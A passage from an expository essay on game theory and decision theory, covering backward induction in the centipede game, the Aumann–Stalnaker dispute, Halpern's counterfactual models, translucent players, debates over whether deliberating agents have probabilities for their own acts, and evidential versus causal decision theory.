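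Ann stops at move 1 because she expects Bob to stop at move 2, and Bob would stop there because he expects Ann to stop at move 3. But Bob gets to move only if Ann continued at move 1, and according to the argument a rational Ann never does that, so it is unclear why he should still expect her to act rationally at move 3.

His answer affects what both of them should do. Suppose that at move 2 Bob thinks Ann will go on at move 3 with probability $q$, and that he would then stop at move 4. Going on is worth $3(1-q) + 6q = 3 + 3q$ to him and stopping is worth 4, so he should go on if $q$ is more than one third. Ann can anticipate this. If she thinks Bob would go on with probability $r$, and she plans to stop at move 3, going on at move 1 is worth $(1-r) + 4r = 1 + 3r$ to her and stopping is worth 2, so she should go on if $r$ is more than one third. A rational Ann might therefore go on because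 she expects Bob to doubt her rationality, in which case his doubt would be mistaken.

### Whether common knowledge of rationality can survive a surprise

The usual defence of backward induction assumed that the players' rationality is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows the players are rational, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Ken Binmore questioned backward induction in 1987, and in a later working paper he treats it as generally accepted that rational players would not necessarily keep to their backward-induction strategies after a deviation.

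Pacuit and Roy (2012), in *Epistemic Game Theory*, consider what Bob could conclude in a short game of this kind when he unexpectedly has the move. Ann may have made a mistake, or she may be rational but doubt that Bob is rational and expects her to choose well later. On either explanation, their rationality is not common knowledge. Philip Reny argued in 1992 that in many games the players can no longer have common knowledge of rationality once play has left the backward-induction path, so an argument that relies on it at every position assumes something impossible. Kaushik Basu had argued in 1990 that no definition of rationality for games in tree form can meet a handful of conditions that each look reasonable. *Rationality and knowledge in game theory*, a survey by Eddie Dekel and Faruk Gul, lists Basu among those who found common knowledge of rationality problematic or inconsistent in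 such games, and Binmore among those who found the standard models incomplete.

One way to avoid the contradiction is to drop the assumption of common knowledge of rationality, which *Backward Induction without Common Knowledge* argues the backward-induction solution does not need. In a centipede game that ends after move 3, Ann stops at that move because stopping gives her 4, while going on gives her 3 and Bob 6. To stop at move 2, Bob has to know only that Ann will choose rationally at move 3. To stop at move 1, Ann has to know that Bob will choose rationally at move 2 and that he will know that she will choose rationally at move 3. Nobody has to know that Ann was rational at move 1, so her going on there does not contradict anything Bob needs to know for his own decision.

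Balkenborg and Winter's *A necessary and sufficient epistemic condition for playing backward induction* generalizes this to games in which a separate agent decides at each position. Backward induction follows exactly when each player knows that the others are rational at later positions. Knowledge of their rationality at earlier positions isn't needed. The condition is consistent, but it still requires Bob to expect Ann's next move to be rational after she has made a move he can't explain. That is easier to accept if different agents make the two moves than if the same person makes both.

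### Aumann's theorem

Robert Aumann kept the stronger assumption and showed that it is consistent. *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995) proves that in games where players see every earlier move and there are no ties between payoffs, common knowledge of rationality leads to the backward-induction outcome.

*A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (2022) explains Aumann's model from the beginning. The model contains a set of possible states, each of which specifies a complete strategy for every player. Each player's information divides the states into groups. The player knows which group contains the actual state but cannot tell the states within that group apart. It knows something if it is true in every state of that group, and it always knows its own strategy.

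Let $h_i^v(s)$ be what player $i$ would get if play began at position $v$ and followed the strategies $s$ from there. Player $i$ is rational at $v$ if there is no alternative strategy $t_i$ for which $i$ knows that

$$h_i^v(t_i, s_{-i}) > h_i^v(s).$$

Aumann calls a player substantively rational if it is rational in this sense at every one of its positions, including those it knows play will not reach. Material rationality requires this only at the positions that play reaches. The 1995 theorem assumes common knowledge of substantive rationality.

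The proof works backwards through the tree, and at each step common knowledge of rationality ensures that the player knows how later movers will choose. The inequality keeps the others' strategies $s_{-i}$ fixed, even at a position $v$ that could arise only if someone had already departed from one of them. The player can therefore always do the calculation, and reaching an unexpected position never changes its result.

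### One game, two verdicts

*Knowledge, Belief and Counterfactual Reasoning in Games*, published by the philosopher Robert Stalnaker in 1996, begins from the observation that deliberating includes reasoning about situations the agent knows will never come about. Stalnaker reached the opposite conclusion to Aumann's, and a game with three moves shows why. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) uses it to compare them. The players always get the same as each other:

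| | Ann stops at move 1 | Bob stops at move 2 | Ann stops at move 3 | Nobody stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Each player gets** | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

By backward induction, Ann goes on at move 3, so Bob goes on at move 2, so Ann goes on at move 1, and each gets 3. Suppose instead that Ann stops at move 1, though she would go on at move 3 if she got there, and that Bob would stop at move 2. Both players know all of this, and the game ends at once with 2 for each.

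Ann's choices are rational. She would get only 1 by continuing at move 1, because Bob would stop, and at move 3 she would rightly prefer 3 to 0. Aumann and Stalnaker disagree about Bob's plan to stop at a position he will never reach.

The plan is irrational on Aumann's definition. Bob knows that Ann's strategy includes going on at move 3. If play began at move 2, he would get 3 by going on and 1 by stopping. So the players' substantive rationality is not common knowledge here, and the example does not contradict the theorem.

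Stalnaker asks what Bob would believe if he actually had the move. He would have learned that Ann is not following the strategy "stop at move 1, go on at move 3". He would have to revise his belief about her strategy, and he might conclude that somebody who has made one strange move will make another. If he thinks Ann will go on at move 3 with probability $q$, going on is worth $3q$ to him and stopping is worth 1, so stopping is rational for any $q$ below one third. Ann knows Bob would react this way, so she is right to stop at move 1. Each player would choose rationally at every position, given what that player would believe there, and this can be common knowledge even though each gets 2 instead of 3.

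Bob seems to hold two incompatible beliefs. He believes that Ann would go on at move 3 if she got there, but also that she will stop at move 3 if she turns out to have gone on at move 1. Stalnaker compares this to beliefs about who wrote *Hamlet*. Someone may believe that if Shakespeare had not written the play, nobody would have. If that person learned that Shakespeare did not write it, they would conclude that somebody else did. The first belief is about what Shakespeare's writing caused, while the conclusion comes from revising beliefs to fit new information. Similarly, Bob can be right about how Ann is disposed to act at move 3 and still be ready to change his mind if he learns that she went on at move 1.

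This adds a belief revision policy to the earlier readings of "if I did $a$". The policy is a rule for what a player would come to believe after a move that contradicts what it thought it knew. Aumann's inequality treats the payoff as a function of strategies, which has a value at every position. Stalnaker accepts that Bob needs such a value but evaluates it with beliefs that Bob would form only after an event to which he now assigns probability zero. Bob's present beliefs don't determine those later beliefs, so a model has to specify the policy separately.

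### Halpern's reconciliation

In a talk called *Substantive Rationality and Backward Induction*, the computer scientist Joseph Halpern recalled a discussion in which Aumann stated the theorem and Stalnaker then stated its negation, apparently with the same definitions. Both were correct, and in a paper with the same title, Halpern (2000) traces the difference to how each interprets "if the player were to reach this position". He builds a model in which both results hold under suitable assumptions.

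Halpern adds a function $f$ to Aumann's states. If $w$ is the actual state and $v$ is a position, $f(w, v)$ is the state most like $w$ in which play reaches $v$. A player is rational at $v$ in Stalnaker's sense if it is rational at $v$ in the state $f(w,v)$, with the information it has there. In their lecture slides, Pacuit and Roy apply this to the three-move game with five states:

| State | Ann at move 1 | Bob at move 2 | Ann at move 3 |
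|---|---|---|---|
| $w_1$ | stops | stops | goes on |
| $w_2$ | goes on | stops | goes on |
| $w_3$ | goes on | stops | stops |
| $w_4$ | goes on | goes on | goes on |
| $w_5$ | goes on | goes on | stops |

Ann can tell all five states apart. Bob can too, except that he cannot distinguish $w_2$ from $w_3$. The actual state is $w_1$, and the closest state in which Bob has the move is $w_2$.

The function $f$ must meet three conditions to be sensible. Play must reach $v$ in the state $f(w,v)$. If play already reaches $v$ in $w$, then $f(w,v)$ must be $w$. The strategies in $f(w,v)$ must agree with those in $w$ from $v$ onwards. The model meets all three conditions, since Bob stops and Ann would go on at move 3 in both $w_1$ and $w_2$.

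In $w_1$, Bob knows that Ann would go on at move 3. He doesn't know this in $w_2$, because for all he can tell the state might be $w_3$. Going on would get him 3 in $w_2$ and 0 in $w_3$, while stopping would get him 1 in either state. There is no alternative that he knows to be better, so he passes Aumann's test when it is applied to the information he would have at move 2. He passes even if he doesn't believe that Ann will blunder, as long as he can't rule it out.

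Halpern's fourth condition rules out this change of mind. If a player considers a course of play after $v$ possible in $f(w,v)$, the player must already have considered it possible in $w$. The five-state model violates the condition because, after the surprise, Bob considers a stop at move 3 possible, which he had excluded before. Halpern proves that if $f$ meets all four conditions, common knowledge of rationality in Stalnaker's sense does lead to backward induction.

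The proof again works backward from the end of the game. Suppose that everyone is known to make the backward-induction moves after some position $v$. If a player reaches $v$ unexpectedly, the fourth condition ensures that this player still expects only those moves. Without ties, departing from backward induction at $v$ would then give the player a strictly lower payoff, so a rational player does not depart. Aumann's theorem is the special case in which the surprise removes no possibilities either, so opinions about later play stay the same.

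Neither theorem specifies which beliefs a player should adopt after a surprise. Aumann's model fixes those beliefs in advance, and Stalnaker's counterexample depends on different ones. An unexpected move may be an isolated mistake, or it may reveal something about how the player will act later. In a later paper, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Stalnaker argues that nobody can settle which it is for all rational agents: "The players must decide, but the theorists should not".

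### Which explanations of a surprise are plausible

Beckmann (2005), in *Preferences, Counterfactuals and Maximisation*, accepts Stalnaker's way of modelling the problem but doubts the counterexample. Beckmann argues that only a model with belief revision policies can justify players' actions by what they would believe in situations that do not arise. But some policies are implausible, and Beckmann argues that requiring players to revise their beliefs plausibly allows backward induction to be defended on weaker assumptions than those Stalnaker lists.

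The three-move game gives some reason to want such a requirement. Bob suspects that Ann, having gone on at move 1, will stop at move 3 and take 0 instead of 3. But going on and then stopping gives Ann at most 1, whatever Bob does, and she could have had 2 at the start. A more charitable explanation of her first move is that she may have expected Bob to cooperate. If she thought he would go on with probability $r$, going on at both moves was worth $(1-r) + 3r = 1 + 2r$ to her, which is more than 2 whenever $r$ is above one half. If Bob accepts this explanation, he should go on, and if Ann foresees that, she should too.

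In 1997, Pierpaolo Battigalli stated this charitable policy as a general principle: a player should interpret what the others do, as far as possible, on the assumption that their strategies are not irrational. A related condition is strong belief in rationality, which means that a player keeps believing the others are rational as long as nothing it has observed contradicts that belief. According to Pacuit and Roy, the dominant view is that backward induction requires rationality and common strong belief in rationality.

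The same policy gives Bob a consistent view of Ann in the three-move centipede game. When she goes on at move 1, he can suppose that she is rational but wrongly expected him to go on too, and so planned to stop at move 3 and collect 4. He therefore still expects her to stop there, and he stops at move 2. He no longer believes that Ann understood him, but he still believes that she acts in her own interest.

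Charity towards past moves can, however, change what would happen off the path even when it leaves the path alone. Bonanno (2021), in *Rational play in games*, shows this with a game taken from Andrés Perea. Player 1 can take 3 and leave player 2 with nothing. Otherwise they choose at the same time, player 1 between $c$ and $d$ and player 2 between $e$, $f$ and $g$:

| | Player 2: $e$ | Player 2: $f$ | Player 2: $g$ |
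|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: $c$** | 2, 2 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1: $d$** | 1, 1 | 1, 2 | 4, 0 |

If player 2 considers only what lies ahead, it reasons that $g$ is always worse for it than $e$ or $f$. Player 1 knows this and prefers $c$, which gives 2, to $d$, which gives 1, so player 2 should choose $e$. If player 2 also asks why player 1 gave up a certain 3, it should choose $f$ instead. Player 1 could get at most 2 from $c$, so giving up the 3 makes sense only if player 1 chose $d$ in the hope of a 4, and $f$ is the best reply to $d$.

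Player 1 takes the 3 in both cases, since neither reply would give it more than 2. Player 2 therefore never moves. The two kinds of reasoning differ in what player 2 would do if it had to move, so no record of actual play could show which of them it would use.

### Whether a strategy needs the moves it rules out

Ann's strategy in the game with equal payoffs was to stop at move 1 and to go on at move 3. In 1991 Ariel Rubinstein asked why a strategy should include an instruction like the one for move 3, which has no use as part of a plan because Ann can reach move 3 only by breaking the plan. He answered that the instruction describes what other players would believe about Ann after she broke her plan, and that a strategy is therefore more than a plan of action.

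This helps to explain why Aumann and Stalnaker could agree on the definitions and still disagree about Bob. The entry "go on at move 3" may mean what Ann would do there, or what Bob would expect of her once she had surprised him, and in Stalnaker's example the two differ. Bonanno mentions another reading for a player whose turn never comes, in which the entry is the move the player makes in the most similar state where the turn does come. He also quotes Halpern, who called the notion of a strategy "one possible culprit for the confusion" about backward induction.

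Aumann found that the argument for stopping immediately in the centipede game needs no assumptions about unreached positions. It is enough for the players to have common knowledge, at the start, that everyone will choose rationally at the positions play does reach. Given that, suppose move 3 is the last move that play could reach in any state compatible with their knowledge. At move 2 Bob would know that Ann will stop at move 3, which gives him 3. He could get 4 by stopping at move 2, so continuing would be irrational, and play could not reach move 3 after all. The same argument rules out every move except the first as the last one reached, so Ann must stop at her first move.

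The proof never asks what a player would do after breaking a strategy, and for Aumann this avoids the paradox entirely. It does require players to judge their choices by what they know when they make them. Aumann gives a three-move example in which players instead judge by what they know at the start. Bob goes on in two states that he can't tell apart at that point. In the first, Ann goes on at move 1 and would stop at move 3, so Bob loses by going on. In the second, Ann stops at move 1 but would go on at move 3, so Bob would gain by going on if he got to move. Because he doesn't know at the start which state is actual, he doesn't know that stopping would be better, and the definition counts him as rational even in the first state. If he used the information that he has the move, he would know he was in the first state.

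The method does not work for all games. In the game with equal payoffs, Aumann's weaker condition holds when Ann stops at once and Bob would have stopped too. Bob never moves, so he makes no irrational move, and Ann chooses well given his strategy. It can therefore be common knowledge that both are rational at the positions they reach, even though each misses the payoff of 3.

Bonanno goes further and removes strategies from the model. A state specifies only the moves that players actually make and what each player believes when its turn comes, so players who never move have no specified beliefs. A player chooses irrationally if the worst result it considers possible from some other act is better than the best result it considers possible from the act it chose.

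To make the comparison possible, Bonanno describes the player's beliefs just before it chooses, when it still considers each of its acts possible. The material conditional "if I do $a$, I get $x$" is then no longer true for every $x$. The player does $a$ in some of the states it considers possible, and the conditional is true in all of those states only if $x$ is the payoff it expects there. This approach avoids both the zero-probability problem and any need for counterfactuals, but it does not describe a player that is already certain of its choice.

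In the game with equal payoffs, Ann believes that stopping brings 2 and going on brings 1, so she stops and is rational. The model does not specify whether Bob would really have stopped. Ann's belief about going on is true as a material conditional merely because she does not go on, but it could be false as a counterfactual, just as someone can believe that a vase will break if dropped when it is made of plastic. Bonanno sees no compelling reason to decide the matter if the aim is only to predict what rational players do.

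Unlike Selten's approach, this one does not exclude empty threats by itself. In the entry game, an entrant that stays out because it expects a price war is rational. No observation contradicts its belief, and the model contains no fact about the incumbent that could make the belief wrong. Bonanno proves that in games where players see every earlier move and nobody moves more than once, the plays in which everyone is rational and has correct and definite beliefs are exactly those that some Nash equilibrium produces. To exclude the empty threat, the theorist has to add an assumption about the entrant's beliefs, for example that it believes the incumbent would act rationally after entry. If several moves remain, the player must also believe that later movers will reason in the same way about those who follow them.

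### When the other players would not stay fixed

In the dispute between Aumann and Stalnaker, a deviation could change another player's beliefs but not their strategy. Bob's strategy was to stop at move 2 whatever Ann did at move 1. In *Game Theory with Translucent Players*, Halpern and Pass (2013) point out that earlier work on counterfactuals in games generally shared this restriction, and they drop it. Their players are translucent, meaning that if one changed its strategy, others might notice and change theirs.

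Their model, a counterfactual structure, again consists of states, each with a strategy for every player. It also gives each player a probability distribution over the states, which puts probability 1 on the player's own actual strategy and beliefs. A conditional expectation given any other strategy would therefore be 0/0, so a function $f$ supplies the missing information. If player $i$ switched to strategy $\sigma_i'$ in state $\omega$, the resulting state would be $f(\omega, i, \sigma_i')$. In that state $i$ must be playing $\sigma_i'$, and if $i$ was already playing it, the state does not change. Otherwise the other players' strategies and beliefs may differ from those in $\omega$, for instance because the switch set off a chain of reactions.

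Write $p_i(\omega')$ for the probability that player $i$ gives to state $\omega'$, and $s_{-i}(\omega')$ for the others' strategies in it. Player $i$ is rational in choosing $\sigma_i$ if, for every alternative $\sigma_i'$,

$$\sum_{\omega'} p_i(\omega')\, u_i\big(\sigma_i,\, s_{-i}(\omega')\big) \;\geq\; \sum_{\omega'} p_i(\omega')\, u_i\big(\sigma_i',\, s_{-i}(f(\omega', i, \sigma_i'))\big).$$

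The left side is the payoff the player expects from keeping its strategy. The right side is the average payoff when each state the player considers possible is replaced by the state that a switch would bring about, with the original probabilities kept. If $f$ leaves the others' strategies unchanged, the right side is the usual value of a unilateral deviation.

The prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs it had in each round of the repeated game, shows what translucency can do. Suppose that Ann and Bob both intend to cooperate, which would give them 3 each, and that Ann thinks Bob would detect a switch to defection with probability $e$ and defect as well. She then considers two states possible. In one, which has probability $e$, her switch would lead to mutual defection and give her 1. In the other, it would go unnoticed and give her 5. Cooperation is best for her when

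$$3 \;\geq\; e \cdot 1 + (1-e) \cdot 5 = 5 - 4e,$$

that is, when $e$ is at least one half. At $e = 0.6$ defecting is worth 2.6, and at $e = 0.4$ it is worth 3.4.

The formula is the same as for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the probability of detection in place of the discount factor. But in the repeated game, the punishment comes in later rounds and both players' strategies stay fixed. Here the game is played only once, and Bob changes his move before he makes it.

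Halpern and Pass introduce the idea with two firms that are each deciding whether to sue the other. Suing brings a small reward $r$, and being sued brings a large penalty $p$. Each board meets behind closed doors, but its decision leaks with probability $\epsilon$, and a firm that learned of a coming lawsuit would sue too. A firm that sues then expects $r - p\epsilon$, so it prefers not to sue whenever $p\epsilon > r$. If the penalty is 100 and the reward is 1, the probability of a leak only has to exceed 1%. Individuals might be translucent in a similar way if their faces show guilt when they are about to defect.

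Their general results concern common counterfactual belief of rationality. Under this condition, each player is rational, believes that the others would remain rational even if that player switched strategies, believes that the others believe this too, and so on. If $f$ respects unilateral deviations, meaning that the others' strategies and beliefs stay the same when one player switches, the strategies compatible with the condition are exactly the rationalizable ones. A strategy is rationalizable if it is a best reply to some belief about opponents who also choose best replies to some beliefs, and so on. In the prisoner's dilemma, only defection is rationalizable, since it gives a higher payoff than cooperation whatever the other player does.

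If $f$ can be any function that meets the basic requirements, far more strategies survive. The condition then excludes a strategy only if it is minimax dominated, meaning that its highest possible payoff is less than the lowest possible payoff of some alternative. The theorist removes such strategies and repeats the test on the rest. Cooperation survives because its highest possible payoff is 3, while the lowest for defection is 1. It would fail only if mutual cooperation had a lower payoff than mutual defection.

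The second result shows how little rationality excludes once a player may believe anything about how others would respond to its switch, so the predictions have to come from $f$. Neither the game's payoffs nor the player's probabilities over the actual state determine $f$. Two players who agree about everything that will happen can still assign different values to $e$, and one will cooperate while the other defects.

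Bonanno would reject some of these beliefs. If player 2 moves without seeing what player 1 has done, then on Bonanno's view player 1 cannot sensibly believe that player 2 will do one thing if player 1 chooses $a$ and another if player 1 chooses $b$, because no causal link connects player 1's choice to player 2's. This criticism does not apply to the firms, because a leak is a causal link, though the description of the game omits it.

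Halpern and Pass give several reasons for not putting the leak into the game tree and then holding strategies fixed as usual. Doing so would require exact probabilities for every possible leak. A player could also change its mind in response to a leak, and that change might leak in turn, so strategies would have no limit to their length. It would also be unclear what a player "intends" to do if it may revise the intention at any time. In a later version of the paper, Halpern and Pass (2018) trace the underlying idea to von Neumann and Morgenstern, who considered a player that somehow "finds out" its adversary's strategy. That analysis corresponds to a single round of removing minimax dominated strategies.

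Translucency also complicates a player's view of itself. A cautious player considering a reckless strategy uses its present, cautious estimates of what would follow, but if it were the kind of player that chose that strategy, it might estimate the risks differently. Halpern and Pass therefore allow a player's present beliefs about a switch to differ from the beliefs it would have after switching, and they test its rationality by its present beliefs.

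*Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (Fourny, 2017) takes the dependence between players to its limit by assuming that they are rational and correctly predict one another in every possible world. If one player had chosen differently, the other would have anticipated it. In the prisoner's dilemma this leaves only mutual cooperation and mutual defection to compare, as when $e = 1$, so the players cooperate. Some games have no such equilibrium, but when one exists it is unique, and no other outcome would make one player better off without making another worse off. Fourny adds that the players need only believe they can predict each other. A player who is wrong about this will still cooperate, even against an opponent who defects.

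## 1977 to 2026: philosophers on whether a deliberating agent can be certain of its choice

Halpern and Pass's players are certain of their own strategies and still consider what would happen if they switched. Some philosophers deny that anyone still making a choice can have that certainty. Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that a decision maker has no probabilities for the acts it is choosing between, and Isaac Levi later defended the same view under the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction". If they are right, the zero-probability problem cannot arise for an agent that is still deliberating, because an agent that is certain it will take the five-dollar bill has already stopped choosing.

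Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, separates two versions of the claim. The weak thesis is that a deliberating agent gives none of its options a probability of zero or one, and the strong thesis is that it gives them no probabilities at all. Both concern only the choice the agent is making now. Levi allows the agent to predict its later choices as it would predict someone else's, which fits Selten's device of splitting a player into separate agents.

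Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, replied that even this weak thesis is too strong. In an endless series of fair coin tosses, the share of heads approaches one half with probability 1, but it remains possible that it won't. Likewise, an agent could assign probability zero to taking an option without fully believing that it won't take it. Levi's own weak thesis excludes only that full belief. An agent that fully believes it won't take the ten-dollar bill doesn't have the ten as an option, even if it could pick the bill up and would prefer it.

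This affects common knowledge of rationality, which Aumann's theorem assumes. A player with such knowledge can sometimes work out which moves it will not make, and on Levi's view those moves are no longer options. Rabinowicz thinks game theorists could often assume only that each player believes that the others are rational and that they believe the same of everyone else. The player would not have to believe anything about its own rationality. He is less sure that this would work for results that start from a shared probability distribution over all combinations of moves, because such a distribution includes each player's probabilities for its own moves.

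### Bets on one's own acts

Spohn and Levi both start from a standard way of measuring probabilities. If a bet pays a dollar if it rains, and someone would either buy or sell it for 45 cents, their probability for rain is 0.45. This number, the price divided by the prize, is the betting rate.

Rabinowicz reconstructs Spohn's argument with an agent that prefers act B to act A by 4 units. If the agent does A, a bet on A that costs 10 and pays 15 gains it 5, so it should take the bet and do A. A bet that costs 4 and pays 6 has the same betting rate but gains only 2, so the agent should decline it. The decision depends on the difference between prize and price, so no betting rate can serve as the agent's probability for A.

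Levi supposes that an agent prefers $a$ to $b$ and can buy a bet that pays $S$ if it chooses $a$. Since it controls the choice, it can make sure of winning, so it should be willing to pay any price up to $S$. Its betting rate on $a$ is therefore 1. If betting rates are probabilities, the agent is certain it will choose $a$, and by the weak thesis $b$ is no longer an option. The only options would then be acts that are permissible under the principles of rational choice, so the principles could never exclude anything. To avoid this, Levi denies that a deliberating agent should have probabilities for its options. He argues that having them would make a theory of choice vacuous, but he doesn't claim that it is incoherent to have them.

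Rabinowicz objects that being willing to do $a$ and bet on it is different from being willing to take the bet. A motorist stuck behind a slow vehicle may want to change lanes and accelerate, but not to accelerate if there is any doubt about changing lanes. Levi answers that an agent deliberating about both the act and the bet controls both. If it doubts whether it will do $a$, it is treating $a$ as something to forecast rather than choose.

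Rabinowicz accepts that offering a bet on an act can change the motive for it, so ordinary bets cannot measure act probabilities. He concludes that the problem is with the measurement. Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, takes the same view, using the example of his confidence that he will fall asleep tonight. A million-dollar bet on falling asleep would keep him awake, but this doesn't show that he had no confidence before the bet.

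Rabinowicz also describes a bet that would not affect the agent's motives. The agent agrees on a price $C$ for a bet that pays $S$ if it does A. Because it has no idea whether it will have to buy or sell the bet, the agreement gives it no reason for or against A. Buying is worth $P(A)S - C$ on average, and selling is worth $C - P(A)S$. If the agent judges the agreement by the worse of these, it will accept only when both are zero, which requires $C = P(A)S$. For a prize of 100 and a probability of 0.3, the only acceptable price is 30. Rabinowicz admits that people rarely have so little idea of what the other party will ask them to do, but his example shows that an act probability can be connected with betting in principle.

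### What an act probability is for

Spohn's simpler argument is that act probabilities have no use. A decision maker picks the act it likes most, however probable that act is. Levi calls such probabilities "a useless epiphenomenon" in deliberation.

Rabinowicz replies that even if an agent's probabilities for its own choices were useless, that would not be a reason to give them up. Someone may have had good evidence yesterday about what they would choose today, and starting to deliberate does not discredit it. The probabilities may even help, since an agent can spend less time on an unattractive option that it is unlikely to choose.

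Hájek adds several awkward consequences of the strong thesis. A man choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq may believe that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. Under the strong thesis he has no probability for going to Iraq, so he can't have one for her worrying. In another case, a woman studies the situation of an unnamed decision maker, forms an opinion about what that person will do, and then discovers that she is that person. Under the strong thesis she would then have to drop the opinion if she is deliberating.

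He also disputes Levi's claim that an agent loses an option by becoming certain it won't take it. A rational agent may doubt its own rationality, or it may be sure that it will choose rationally and still need to work out which option is rational. And a diner who is certain of ordering the red wine is still able to order the white. Levi counts an act as an option only if the agent has not ruled it out, while Hájek counts whatever the agent is able to do. An agent that is certain of taking the five can therefore still compare it with the ten under Hájek's definition, but would first have to give up its certainty under Levi's.

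In *Deliberation and Prediction* (2016), Katia Vavova agrees that some of the arguments Hájek criticises are bad, but objects that he overlooks the most plausible version of the view and the best argument for it. Levi allows outside observers to make predictions, but *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) considers whether a free agent's choice may sometimes be unpredictable even to an observer with full information about the agent, and even if the agent does not decide at random.

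In 2002 the philosopher James Joyce replied to Levi that intentions are beliefs that help to justify themselves. Deciding to do A gives an agent excellent evidence that it will do A, better than its past behaviour could. But Joyce agreed with Levi that "I am likely to do A, so I should do A" is always bad reasoning.

Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, use this agreement to partly reconcile the opposing views. (The title plays on Hájek's name for the strong thesis, "Deliberation Annihilates Reflexive Credences".) They point out that gaps in a person's probabilities are common. For example, Miss Marple was 75% confident until lunch that the butler did it, and she is now thinking about new evidence. Reporting her confidence as 75% would be misleading, and she has no new figure yet. Deliberating about an act may suspend a person's probability for that act in the same way.

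Liu and Price take their deeper reason from the philosopher Richard Moran. People normally answer the question of whether they believe something by considering whether it is true. In the same way, someone making a choice answers "What will I do?" by considering what to do. Liu and Price imagine a host at breakfast who asks a guest whether he will have toast and also whether he expects to order it. While the guest is deciding, the second question only repeats the first. On this account, deliberation excludes predicting one's own act from evidence, as one might predict a stranger's, but it doesn't exclude the knowledge that comes from having decided. *Ramsey and Joyce on deliberation and prediction* (2018), also by Liu and Price, concludes that Joyce and the tradition that denies act probabilities disagree mostly about words such as "intention" and "belief".

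This explains why it is odd to forecast one's own choice while making it, but the agent with the banknotes may have become certain by deciding. If it now wants to check its decision, it needs a value for taking the ten-dollar bill, which it is certain it will not do. Whether it can find that value depends on how it calculates the value of an act.

### Evidential and causal value when an act has probability zero

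The two main theories of rational choice use different formulas. Evidential decision theory, which Richard Jeffrey set out in 1965, values an act by how well things can be expected to go given the news that the agent performs it:

$$V(a) = \sum_K P(K \mid a)\, u(a, K).$$

Causal decision theory values it by what it can be expected to bring about:

$$U(a) = \sum_K P(K)\, u(a, K).$$

Each $K$ is a complete hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about depend on what it does, and $u(a, K)$ is the payoff of $a$ if that hypothesis is true. The formulas differ only in that the evidential one weights the hypotheses by their probabilities conditional on the act, while the causal one uses their unconditional probabilities. Each conditional probability is a ratio with $P(a)$ as its denominator, so $V(a)$ is undefined when $P(a) = 0$. The causal formula doesn't divide by $P(a)$, so if the agent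 is sure that taking the ten-dollar bill would get it ten dollars, then $U(\text{ten}) = 10$, even if it is also sure that it will take the five-dollar bill.

The formulas can also disagree when both are defined. In the cosmic ray example, the evidential formula gives the ten a value of only two dollars. Suppose the rays have a one in a thousand chance of hitting the agent, and do eight dollars' worth of damage whichever bill it takes. The causal formula then gives $0.001 \times 2 + 0.999 \times 10 = 9.992$ for the ten and $0.001 \times (-3) + 0.999 \times 5 = 4.992$ for the five. The difference is the correct five dollars, because the agent does not treat taking the ten as a sign that it has been hit.

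The causal formula depends on the agent having suitable hypotheses and assigning them reasonable probabilities. An agent that wrongly thinks the ten-dollar bill is a forgery will leave it on the table and may never learn that it is real, like the entrant that never tests the threat of a price war.

The formula also sometimes requires act probabilities. Hájek points out that if an agent's acts are correlated with the hypotheses $K$, it cannot have probabilities for the hypotheses without having probabilities for the acts. Levi draws the opposite conclusion from this connection, arguing that if a deliberating agent has no act probabilities, then cases in which the causal and evidential theories disagree because of such a correlation are not proper decision problems.

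### Two ways to define the missing probability

One repair to the evidential formula is to take conditional probabilities as basic and not define them by a ratio. Hájek favours this. An agent can then have a value for $P(K \mid a)$ even if $P(a)$ is zero or if it has no probability for $a$ at all, which makes the repair available to supporters of the strong thesis too. The ratio survives as a rule that these primitive conditional probabilities must obey:

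$$P(K \text{ and } a) = P(K \mid a)\, P(a).$$

When $P(a) = 0$, both sides are zero whatever $P(K \mid a)$ is, so the rule no longer restricts $P(K \mid a)$. An agent that is certain of taking the five can consistently believe that it would get ten dollars if it took the ten, or that it would get nothing. The probabilities conditional on taking the ten must still add up to 1 and assign probability 1 to taking the ten, but these requirements don't determine how much the agent expects to get by taking it.

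The other repair replaces the single probability distribution with an ordered list of distributions, called a lexicographic probability. The first distribution, $P_1$, represents what the agent takes to be the case. If $P_1$ gives an event probability zero, the agent computes probabilities conditional on it from the next distribution on the list that gives that event positive probability.

With the banknotes, $P_1$ puts probability 1 on taking the five, and $P_2$ covers the cases in which the agent takes the ten. Suppose $P_2$ gives probability $r$ to cosmic rays being the cause and $1-r$ to a harmless slip. The ten is then worth

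$$2r + 10(1-r) = 10 - 8r.$$

If $r$ is 0, the agent values the ten at ten dollars. If $r$ is above 5/8, it values the ten at less than five dollars and prefers its choice. $P_1$ does not constrain $r$.

A tremble of probability $\varepsilon$ mixes the two distributions with weights $1-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the probabilities conditional on taking the ten remain those given by $P_2$. Selten assumes that a slip changes nothing else relevant to the payoff, which sets $r$ to zero, whereas sequential equilibrium allows any beliefs that some suitable sequence of trembles would produce. Both repairs give the evidential formula a value at probability zero, but the agent needs a further reason to think that value is correct.

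### Murder Lesion

The causal formula has a different problem when an agent's choice is evidence about what the choice would cause. Andy Egan published several such cases in 2007. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, gives a numerical version of one of them, Murder Lesion.

An assassin has a gun aimed at King Alfred. If the assassin kills him, a golden age begins, which is worth 10. If the shot misses, Alfred has the assassin tortured, which is worth −10. Not shooting is worth 0. Of the people in the assassin's position, 30% have a brain lesion that makes their hands tremble, so they always miss. The lesion also gives many of them the nerve to kill, and 70% shoot. Only 10% of people without the lesion shoot, and they never miss.

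Since the lesion decides whether a shot hits, the causal value of shooting is

$$U(\text{shoot}) = 10\,(1 - P(\text{lesion})) - 10\,P(\text{lesion}) = 10 - 20\,P(\text{lesion}).$$

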